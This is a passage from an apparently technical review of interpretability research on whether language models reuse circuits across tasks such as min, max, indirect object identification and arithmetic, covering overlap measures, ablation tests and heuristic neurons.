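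Attribution scores could also reveal such a reversal. Suppose the prompt contains 3 and 10, and the metric for both tasks is the logit of 3 minus the logit of 10. Patching in the signal that the first number is larger should raise the metric for max and lower it for min. A shared comparison neuron would have a positive score on one task and a negative score on the other, while a neuron in a separate max selector would score near zero on min. The usual metric, the correct logit minus the incorrect one, would hide the reversal because its sign also flips between the tasks.

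With three numbers, a single switch at the end may no longer be enough. At each number after the first, Qwen seems to record whether that number is the largest so far. For the list 3, 7, 5, that would be "yes" for 7 and "no" for 5. The researchers suspect that the model then works backwards to the last "yes" and returns that number, or the first number if there is no "yes".

These records identify the maximum but not always the minimum. The lists (7, 3, 5) and (7, 5, 3) both give the records "no" and "no", but the minimum is second in one list and third in the other. To find it, the model would need something else, such as a record of whether each number is the smallest so far. Min and max could therefore use the same comparison for pairs of numbers but partly different mechanisms for longer lists.

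The evidence for the three-number mechanism is weaker. Patching moved the logits in the predicted direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. In layer 20, a head at the final position attends to the largest number, but the group does not explain how the head uses the earlier records to do this.

### Do other models compare numbers by size?

Llama 3 8B may not compare numbers the way Qwen does. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. If the model compared overall size, it should have made the most mistakes when only the units differed. Instead, its error rate was highest for hundreds, at 8%, compared with 6% for units and 3% for tens.

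They also found that Llama represents each decimal digit on its own circle. A model that compares digits would need to prioritize the hundreds, then the tens, then the units, which differs from Qwen's procedure. But their interventions on these circles used addition problems, so the results don't show that Llama compares numbers digit by digit. Llama also represents each number up to 999 as one token, while Qwen uses a separate token for each digit.

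The comparison may also happen at a different depth in other models or tasks. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined 14 models on tasks that involve choosing among candidate answers. Their middle layers compressed the prompt, and the candidates interacted mainly in late layers. Researchers should therefore locate the comparison in each model before measuring overlap there, rather than assume it happens halfway through the network.

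### Can one attention head support both min and max?

In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) prove that a single attention head can need far greater resources than two heads to support both min and max. In their setting, a head reads a list of n whole numbers between 1 and M and produces one vector, a weighted average of the vectors assigned to the numbers. From that vector, one linear classifier must correctly identify the minimum and another the maximum for every possible list.

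The theorem states that

d(1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋)

where d is the number of dimensions in the head's output, p is the number of binary places in each entry of the assigned vectors, ℓ is the maximum length of those vectors, and the brackets on the right mean rounding down. If M is at least about n², the left side must grow in proportion to n. At least one of d, p and log ℓ must therefore grow at least as fast as the square root of n.

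Max is easier when larger numbers receive more attention, but min is easier when smaller ones do. However the head assigns its weights, some set of about √M numbers will have weights that either never fall or never rise as the numbers get larger. Suppose they never fall, and the set includes 3 and 7. In a list with one 3 and ninety-nine 7s, the 3 contributes at most 1% of the output, but the min classifier still has to detect it. To do this for every number in the set, the head needs many dimensions or very precise vectors.

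Two heads avoid the conflict because one can favour small numbers and the other large ones. Hsu and Xu construct such heads with about 8 ln M dimensions each, or 111 for numbers up to a million. Every entry in the assigned vectors is 1 or −1. If M grows as a power of n, the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of n.

Separate heads for min and max would therefore be unsurprising, but the theorem doesn't show that trained models have them. For a list of two numbers, the right side of the inequality is zero, so the theorem rules out nothing. Real heads are large enough to satisfy the inequality for longer lists too. A head in Qwen2.5-7B has 128 dimensions, so with ten binary places and vectors no longer than 1, the left side would be 1,408, which is enough for any list of up to about 2,800 numbers. Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee that one head can do both tasks.

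The setting also leaves out much of a real transformer, since it has one layer, no information about the order of the list, and only linear classifiers after the head. Hsu and Xu say they don't know how to extend the bound to nonlinear classifiers in general. In Qwen, the layer-14 head only passes on a number, and the nonlinear MLP blocks after it do the comparison.

The theorem also requires one output to support both answers at once, but a model that has already read "min" or "max" needs to support only one answer. In Hsu and Xu's construction, reversing the sign of a head's attention scores turns a min head into a max head, so a single head could serve both tasks if the word in the prompt controlled that sign. That head would score highly on both tasks while attending to the smallest element in one and the largest in the other.

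## What do high and low overlap show?

High overlap between the circuits for two tasks could mean that a model solves both with the same algorithm, or only that both depend on parts the model uses for almost everything. Several studies favour the first interpretation and support it with other experiments. But Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap heavily, so high overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Low overlap is ambiguous too, because two tasks can share a computation even when few components make the cutoff for both.

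### Names and colours in GPT-2

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. One was indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case in interpretability. For example, if Matthew and Robert are at school together and the next sentence begins "Robert gave a ring to", the model should answer "Matthew". The other, Colored Objects, describes three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

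Patching suggested that the model handles both tasks in similar steps. Some heads detect the word that occurs twice (Robert, or pencil). Other heads use this information to influence "mover heads", which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The main difference is that in IOI, inhibition heads stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, a different set of heads passes on information about which object the question concerns.

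The two circuits shared 25 heads. The IOI circuit had four others: three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The Colored Objects circuit had three others. The Jaccard index is therefore 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads.

Merullo and his co-authors then tried to make GPT-2 Medium process Colored Objects more like IOI. The model always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads attended to the colours without favouring the wrong ones. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

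The higher accuracy is not very surprising, since the researchers' intervention gave the heads information about which colours were wrong. Better evidence is that the mover heads then attended less to those colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The inhibition heads can apparently influence the mover heads in the same way on both tasks, even though the inhibition heads belong to only one of the two circuits. The 78% overlap therefore leaves out some of what the tasks have in common.

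For comparison, Merullo and colleagues examined the greater-than task in the same model. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three (17%) also contributed to IOI and four (22%) to Colored Objects. The researchers cite the contrast as evidence that circuits don't overlap heavily by default. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 78%, because they are fractions of one circuit and because nine of the 18 components are MLP blocks, while the other two circuits contain only heads. Counting only heads and dividing by the union gives Jaccard indices of about 0.09 and 0.12, still far below 0.78.

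### Numbers and months

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied tasks that are more alike. GPT-2 Small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months in short sentences, such as "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". The researchers removed components one at a time for as long as the model kept at least 80% of its original logit difference.

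Four heads remained in all three circuits. Ablating any one of them reduced performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. Ablating MLP block 9 reduced it by more than 90% on every task.

The researchers also examined what these components do. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals in random order, the head linked the months but not the numerals. Head 9.1 attends to the latest member of the sequence and promotes the next one. The correct answer usually became the model's top prediction only after MLP block 9. These findings are better evidence of a shared method than the overlap, because they show the same components playing the same role for different kinds of sequence.

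Some of the overlap may still come from the prompts. All three tasks used the same sentence templates, so a head that only carried a word from one fixed position to another could appear in all three circuits.

In Llama-2-7B, ablating the heads from any of the three sequence circuits made the model fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating random heads made it fail on 20% to 33%. Lan and colleagues take this to suggest that sequence continuation and arithmetic share circuits. But random heads are a weak control, because most heads matter little for any task, and removing heads that the model needs for everything would also destroy its arithmetic. A better comparison would be how much the same ablations damage a task without numbers.

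### Ten ways to edit a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested whether overlap predicts what a circuit can do. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, including copying, repeating and reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end. Another operation, "echo", copies the string and then writes its last symbol again. For each operation, they learned which neuron activations to keep and which to replace with their average.

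Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Two random circuits that each kept 16% of the activations, a typical size here, would have an index of about 0.09. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more with one another, with values from 0.36 to 0.42, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of those operations.

But the circuits in that cluster were bad at one another's tasks:

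| Operations A and B | Jaccard index | Accuracy of A's circuit on B | Accuracy of B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| Echo and copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap and copy | 0.37 | 65% | 16% |
| Swap and reverse | 0.42 | 27% | 1% |
| Reverse and shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |

The pair with the lowest overlap in the table includes the circuit that transferred best. The repeat circuit could perform the copy task, but transfer failed in the other direction, even though a model could repeat a string by copying it twice.

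The failures are hard to interpret because of how the group ran these tests. When they tested the copy circuit on swapping, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation on copy prompts. All of those prompts contain the word "copy", so a neuron that depends only on that word hardly varies, and the method can leave it out without making the circuit worse at copying. Its average activation may then still signal "copy" during the swap test. The circuit might therefore fail at swapping because it receives the wrong instruction, even if it contains many of the neurons needed for swapping. The same problem would arise if researchers found a max circuit using only max prompts and then tested it on min.

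Transfer can also look better than it is when two tasks share part of their output. Mondorf and colleagues found that the copy circuit scored 0.64 on swapping when averaged over all symbols, but 0.01 on the symbols that differ between the two tasks. A score of 1 means the circuit gives the same output probabilities as the whole model. Multi-digit numbers cause the same problem. The min and max of 71 and 78 both begin with 7, so if a model writes one digit at a time, only the second digit shows which operation it performed.

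The group also tested unions of circuits. The repeat circuit alone solved 6% of echo problems and the reverse circuit alone solved none, but their union solved 78%. The researchers see this as a sign of some modularity. They also suggest that adding the second circuit may push the model's activations towards another task it can already do, in which case the two circuits need not be building blocks of echo.

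### Circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap

Li and Subramani argue that these three studies don't distinguish between a shared algorithm and components that every task needs. To separate the two, they compared six mostly unrelated tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

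EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for different tasks overlapped more (a mean Jaccard index of 0.56) than EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task (0.23). In Gemma 2, the circuits for IOI and logical expressions were identical, although identifying who received a ring has little to do with evaluating "true and false".

Overlap doesn't show how much the shared components matter, so the two researchers also ablated the circuits. If D(A | B) is the number of percentage points of accuracy that task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit, the specificity gap for task A is

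gap(A) = D(A | A) − average of D(A | B) over all the other tasks B

For example, suppose a model loses 60 points on max when researchers ablate the max circuit, and 45, 50 and 55 points when they ablate the circuits for three other tasks. The other circuits average 50 points, so the gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as ablating the other tasks' circuits does on average.

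The average gaps depended heavily on the size of the components:

| Circuits made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps were 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1. Setting components to their average activation instead of zero gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

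The comparison with random ablations showed that the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks were important to most of the tasks but not specific to them. High overlap between min and max at this level is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because the circuits for addition and science questions might overlap just as much.

The average specificity gap among min, max, sum and product would be close to zero if all four used one arithmetic circuit, but also if their circuits contained only general-purpose components. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by including tasks unrelated to arithmetic.

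### What do the shared components do?

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks perform general functions, such as retrieving stored knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form. They did not analyse the blocks, so this is only a plausible guess.

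They did look at where the three heads attend from the end of the prompt. One gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt. This pattern is common in transformers and usually means that the head contributes little. Another gives 42% to that marker and 39% to the body of the prompt, and on the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

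The remaining head, number 18 in layer 15, gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in logical expressions and 47% to the names in IOI. This suggests that it attends to whatever items the current task is about. Researchers who compared only sum and product might instead describe it as a head that reads operands and count it as part of a shared arithmetic mechanism.

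Circuits can also overlap because one component does several unrelated things. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same block and still appear to share it. Consistent with this explanation, the neuron circuits had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which had values between 0.35 and 0.56. Comparing neurons instead of blocks may not remove the problem completely, since many neurons are polysemantic too.

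The format of the prompts is another likely cause of high overlap. Under RelP, the heads and MLP blocks for the colour questions overlapped with those for the science questions by 0.46 to 0.86. The two sets of questions require different knowledge, but both are multiple-choice. The corrupted prompts probably strengthened the effect, because they kept the question and only changed the order of the answers. A component that recalls a scientific fact could have much the same activation on the original and corrupted prompts and receive a low score, while one that finds the letter of the correct answer would receive a high score. Similarly, asking for the min, max, sum and product of the same lists in the same template would favour components that read the list and write a number.

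### Why was addition different?

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task. For this test, they counted a component only if it ranked in the top 10% on all 1,000 of a task's prompts. On five of the six tasks, ablating the shared core did the most damage. The components exclusive to a task usually affected other tasks at least as much as their own.

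Addition was the exception. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the models' accuracy on that task but an average of only 25% on the others. This is good evidence that the models have components for addition that they don't need for answering science questions or identifying names.

The components exclusive to addition in this comparison might be just as important for multiplication or for finding a maximum, since none of the other tasks involved calculating with numbers. They also probably include several whole MLP blocks, each of which could serve many different functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% of components included all 28 MLP blocks on addition prompts but an average of only 17 on ARC Challenge.

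### How can low overlap hide a shared computation?

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they also varied a lot between prompts for the same task. Under EAP-IG, a task's circuit contained a median of 3.9% of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on an individual prompt. For example, about four of every 100 important neurons for 47 + 63 might belong to the addition circuit, so comparing that circuit with one for multiplication would leave out the other 96.

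Low neuron overlap between a sum and a product is hard to interpret unless we know how much two sums overlap with each other. If the model uses mostly different neurons for 47 + 63 and 21 + 15, it could also use mostly different neurons for 47 × 63 without treating multiplication as a special case. A bag of heuristics would produce this kind of variation, but so could a general operation that represents each number with different neurons.

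Some of the variation may come from using neurons as the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. On addition, the share of an individual prompt's circuit that also belonged to the task circuit rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The model may therefore process different additions more similarly than its neurons suggest. On most other tasks, features varied between prompts almost as much as neurons did.

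The neurons or features that recur may not determine the answer. Ablating the 256 features common to IOI prompts left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. When the two researchers ablated the top features for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Overlap between two such circuits would mostly reflect how similar their templates are.

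The Jaccard index can also be low because the circuits differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit had 173 neurons and the circuit for the colour questions had about 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.025.

The reported circuit sizes suggest that these circuits share more neurons than their Jaccard indices imply. The circuits for the other five tasks contained an average of 63 of the 173 ARC Challenge neurons. Even if the ARC Easy circuit contained all 173, the other four would still contain an average of about 35 each, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would contain about two. So there seems to be a general-purpose core among the neurons too. The addition circuit was again more distinctive. The other circuits contained an average of 25 of its 851 neurons, compared with about nine expected by chance.

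Backup components can reduce overlap too. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well on the same task. If two heads can do the same job, a search might keep one for numerals and the other for months. Overlap also depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important. In their GPT-2 circuits, ablating head 1.5 reduced performance by 28% on numerals and 19% on number words, and the head was absent from the months circuit. It would count as important to number words with a 15% cutoff but not with a 20% cutoff.

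These problems may get worse in larger models, which have more components that could perform the same function. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for Colored Objects. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large but none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, four of the top IOI heads acted as mover heads on both tasks, and another acted as a negative mover on both. The lack of overlap among the top ten heads therefore did not mean that the model used unrelated methods for the two tasks.

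Studies of language tasks have found a similar mismatch. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as grammar, with five that depend on abilities such as reasoning or world knowledge. Across five models, the circuits for the two groups overlapped little, but the circuits for the form tasks also overlapped little with each other. Judging by overlap, the models had no common mechanism for linguistic form.

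Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. The circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and the circuits for functional tasks performed other functional tasks better than formal ones. The researchers conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms that the overlap doesn't reveal. But the results of Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections useful for many tasks can also produce high faithfulness, so better transfer within a group doesn't prove that its tasks share an algorithm.

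### Does reuse help models generalise?

Li and Subramani point out that non-specific circuits are a defect only if we expect each task to have its own circuit. Training may instead favour components that a model can reuse for many purposes, which could help it generalise. Their example is in-context learning, where a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, probably by reusing its operations for finding and linking information. If so, the shared core is worth studying in its own right.

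This is plausible, and the head that attends to digits, truth values and names could be an example. But a model could use that head to find 3 and 7 in any prompt and then look up their product, 21, in a table, so high overlap between sum and product might mean only that the model reads its input in a general way.

The two researchers say it is still an open question whether reuse on one task predicts generalisation to related tasks. Their data on OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, give some reason for caution. They measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that recurred on at least 95% of the prompts for the same task. This share was highest early in training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, when accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still around chance. On addition, it then fell to between 7% and 19% for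 the rest of the main training run. This is reuse within a task rather than between tasks, but it shows that a model can rely on the same components from prompt to prompt before it has a working method.

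## Do the shared components run an algorithm or many small lookups?

An overlap score for sum and product measures how many components the two operations share, not what those components compute. Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons behind arithmetic in Llama3-8B and concluded that the model uses a bag of heuristics, or partial rules, rather than a robust algorithm or a table of answers. Later research found more order among these neurons, and researchers still disagree about whether enough partial rules amount to an algorithm.

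### Finding the neurons that matter

To locate the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched in activations from random prompts with different answers, such as "21 + 17 =" (38) for "226 − 68 =" (158). They scored each component by

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where r is the original answer, r′ is the other prompt's answer, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. If patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, and the effect is 1.25. The measure uses relative changes, so a small rise in an unlikely answer can count for more than a large fall in the correct one.

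They then trained a linear classifier at each layer and position to read the answer from the model's activations. It succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards, so they patched the MLP neurons in those layers one at a time. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Over 16 layers, this is 3,200 neurons for each operation.

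### Five kinds of rule

The group plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300 and checked which numbers its output vector promoted. They sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type of heuristic | What the neuron responds to | Example in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or answer within an interval | A layer-31 neuron for sums around 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | The remainder after division by a fixed number | A layer-17 neuron for operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
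| Digit pattern | Particular digits in particular places | A layer-31 neuron for sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | A layer-30 neuron that promotes 0 in subtractions such as 68 − 68 |
| Multiple results | A few unrelated answers, in division only | A layer-24 neuron for the quotients 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Some neurons are direct heuristics, which respond to both operands and promote matching answers. Others are indirect heuristics, which respond to one operand and write information that later layers can use, so the heuristics don't all act independently on the answer.

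To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the k prompts to which a rule applied with the k prompts on which the neuron was most active. If the two lists shared at least 60% of their prompts, they labeled the neuron with that rule, and a neuron could have several labels. For direct heuristics, they ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that its output vector gives to the correct answer. By this method, 91% of the important neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

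The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. "The first number is even" applies to half of all prompts, so a neuron with random activations would match it about 50% of the time. The same neuron would match "the answer ends in 5" only about 10% of the time. Some labels for broad rules may therefore be due to chance, especially since the group compared each neuron with many possible rules.

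Arora and colleagues found similar neurons using attribution scores instead of activations. They studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each last digit, they found at least one neuron whose scores clearly separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. One layer-28 neuron scored higher on a random sum ending in 5 than on a random sum with a different last digit 99.5% of the time.

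They also looked for neurons that tracked remainders after division by other numbers. Apart from 10, they found strong examples only for 2 and 5. Both divide 10, so these remainders depend only on the last digit. The tens-digit neurons were noisier and may have tracked the approximate size of the sum instead.

### One addition, step by step

Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 using rules like these. Indirect heuristics first register facts about the operands, for example that one ends in 7 and the other is between 30 and 40. Later neurons use those facts to promote possible answers. The numbers below are invented to show how the rules combine:

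| Rule that applies | Answers it promotes | Increase in logit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 60 and 89 | 60, 61, …, 89 | 2 |
| The answer is between 80 and 109 | 80, 81, …, 109 | 2 |
| The answer ends in 5 | 5, 15, 25, … | 2 |
| The answer is odd | 1, 3, 5, … | 1 |

The correct answer, 85, satisfies all four rules and gains 7. The next-highest answers gain 5. Of these, 65 and 75 fall outside the second range, 95 and 105 fall outside the first, and 81, 83, 87 and 89 don't end in 5. The model chooses 85 even though no neuron stores the fact that 47 + 38 = 85.

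Removing a rule produces a characteristic error. Without the rule "the answer ends in 5", the model can't choose among 81, 83, 85, 87 and 89. If the first range is removed instead, 85 ties with 95 and 105, so the model may be wrong by a multiple of ten.

### Does removing a rule affect the right problems?

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules in two ways. They first switched off all the neurons labeled with a given rule and compared 100 prompts to which the rule applied with 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts to which the rule applied, a larger drop than on the others. They attribute the remaining accuracy to overlapping rules and to neurons that don't fire on every prompt they should.

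For each prompt, they then used the operands and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

The second experiment is good evidence that the labels identify neurons the model uses for a particular problem, but weaker evidence that the rules are the whole mechanism. For direct heuristics, the labelling method selects neurons that promote the correct answer, so removing them should lower accuracy however the model calculated that answer. A model that added by an exact procedure would also need neurons to turn the result into a token, and some of those neurons might respond to ranges and last digits.

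In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public checkpoints, the heuristics developed gradually across checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000. At the intermediate checkpoints, the heuristic neurons that survived to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint, so the model probably didn't start with a different method and later replace it with heuristics.

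But Pythia-6.9B is bad at arithmetic. After training, it got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. A model that learned arithmetic well might develop differently.

### Neurons that serve more than one operation

In Llama3-8B, the circuits for all four operations share three attention heads, one for copying each operand and one for the operator. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads, while multiplication needs 20.

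According to the group's lists of heads, all six subtraction heads also belong to the multiplication circuit, but the Jaccard index for that pair is only 6/20 = 0.30. Addition shares four of its six heads with multiplication, for an index of 4/22 = 0.18. Both indices are low mainly because the multiplication circuit is large, with 20 heads.

Each operation's circuit had 3,200 important neurons, and the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.54. Because the circuits are equal in size, a pair with this index shares about 70% of its neurons, or 2,240 out of 3,200. Random sets with 200 neurons in each layer would share about 45, for an index of 0.007. Nikankin and colleagues nevertheless call the overlap relatively low and analyse each operation separately.

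The group also states that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique. This is probably the percentage of two operations' combined important neurons that are important for only one of them. If 45% of each operation's neurons belonged to no other operation, no pair could have an index above 0.38.

Even the 70% doesn't show that the operations share a general procedure. For example, a neuron that promotes every number ending in 5 could score highly for both sum and product even if the model looked up the last digits of 7 + 8 and 3 × 5 in separate tables.

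In this example, the neuron would never help with both operations on the same list. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, ten have a sum ending in 5 and nine have a product ending in 5, but no pair has both, because a product ending in 5 requires two odd numbers, and their sum is even. Averaging attribution scores over many lists would hide this difference.

The example is hypothetical, since Arora and colleagues examined only sums. To find out what a shared neuron does, researchers would need to plot its activation separately for each operation. The neuron might represent the last digit of the answer in both operations, or it might represent the last digit of the sum in addition and the size of an operand in the other operation.

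In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) made this kind of comparison across prompt formats. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, then found the important neurons for each format in three Llama 3 models. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap among the three formats was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

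For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and averaging out the others in the late layers preserved nearly all the model's performance. These neurons probably don't depend on exact text such as "47 + 38 =", because they also work when the numbers appear in a story. But they didn't always play the same role. Only 31% received exactly the same types of heuristic label in all three formats (54% for addition and 20% for multiplication). Partial agreement was higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between the labels for two formats.

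Naganna and colleagues also studied problems that the model solved in one format but not another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. They conclude that most failures come from a shared circuit being in the wrong state. That may be right, but these neurons promote answers directly, so the transfer may have supplied the correct answer without fixing the calculation.

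### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B produces the digits of a sum largely independently. They started with three-digit additions and subtractions that involved no carrying or borrowing. For each neuron and digit position, they calculated a Fisher score,

F = Σ n(μ − M)² / Σ nσ²

with both sums running over the pairs of digits that can occur in that position. For each pair, n is the number of prompts, μ is the neuron's average activation and σ² is the variance. M is the neuron's average over all the prompts. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both have the pair 7, 1 in the units column. A neuron has a high units score if its activation changes with that pair but varies little among prompts that share it.

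The researchers grouped high-scoring neurons into circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, then swapped one circuit's activations between prompts. They replaced the units circuit's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
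| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The table shows how often the model changed its answer to an addition problem in exactly the predicted way. The success rates are far from 100%, but most of the increase in probability went to answers with only the intended digit changed. This would be surprising if the neurons formed a collection of rules not organised by digit.

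Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits. In a small exploratory analysis, they found a neuron for even answers in the units circuit and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. Each pattern depends on a single digit. But some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found fit this explanation less well because their patterns depend on more than one digit. Recognising answers between 150 and 180, for example, requires both the hundreds and the tens digit.

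Together, the digit circuits include about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer, compared with 1.5% for the heuristics. Many of those neurons may respond to a digit without affecting the answer much. The reported results also use whichever Fisher score threshold made each intervention work best, which probably makes the circuits look somewhat more effective than they are.

A circuit for each digit position could still be a lookup table. The units circuit could either store the sums of all 100 digit pairs or calculate them. The Fisher score can't distinguish these cases because it treats each pair as a separate category. Stored digit sums can be part of a general procedure, but only if the model also handles carries.

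To test whether the units circuit also supplies the carry, Baeumel and colleagues took its activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. If the circuit did supply the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of answers like 572 rose the most, so the model probably computes carries elsewhere.

This result also bears on whether the model combines a rough size with a last digit, as in the example of 47 + 38. A model that does this should prefer 582 after the swap, because the original answer, 578, is closer to 582 than to 572. The 200 test pairs presumably included some in which the answer without the carry was closer. Analyzing the two kinds of pair separately would show whether the tens digit stays fixed or the model picks the number closest to the original answer that has the right last digit.

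The two studies disagree about how many neurons different operations share. Baeumel and colleagues found an average overlap of 9% to 20% between addition and subtraction, depending on the digit position, compared with the 70% implied by the results of Nikankin and colleagues. The 70% figure is an average over all pairs of operations, and the studies ranked neurons differently. A neuron can respond strongly to one column of digits without affecting the answer, or affect many answers without responding to any single column.

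The overlap counts in *Modular Arithmetic* also have a problem. The tens circuits for addition and subtraction in layer 15 share two neurons whether the comparison uses the top 50 or the top 1,000. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from that layer would share about 70. At least one of the lists probably contained fewer than 1,000 neurons. If so, the percentages at the larger cutoffs are too low.

### Can partial rules amount to an algorithm?

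*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics, but periodic representations of numbers appear on both sides. It classifies Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock account, in which a model adds angles on a helix, as algorithmic, and another study's combination of size and parity features as heuristic. The same neurons might therefore fit either description, depending on whether researchers focus on what individual neurons respond to or on how the model produces those responses.

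Within a limited range, partial rules can give the same answers as a general procedure. The last digit of a sum and the block of ten it falls in determine the sum exactly. For sums up to 999, ten last-digit rules and about 100 rules for overlapping ranges would be enough. A table for the same sums would need 500,500 entries, counting 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 separately. A model with these rules would also solve pairs that weren't in its training data, provided each rule fired on every pair it should.

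Under the definition of a general operation used here, such a model would perform general addition on numbers with sums up to 999. The term "lookups" would then describe how the model stores the procedure more than which problems it can solve. But the model would need a new range rule to recognise sums between 1,150 and 1,180, whereas column addition works on longer numbers without new rules.

Each range neuron could have learned separately which pairs of operands to respond to. Alternatively, an earlier component could add the two numbers, and each neuron could respond when the total falls within its range. In the second case, the model would add the numbers once, and the apparent rules would only help convert the total into a token. The neurons' activations could look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing intermediate quantities, for example by changing the total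 directly.

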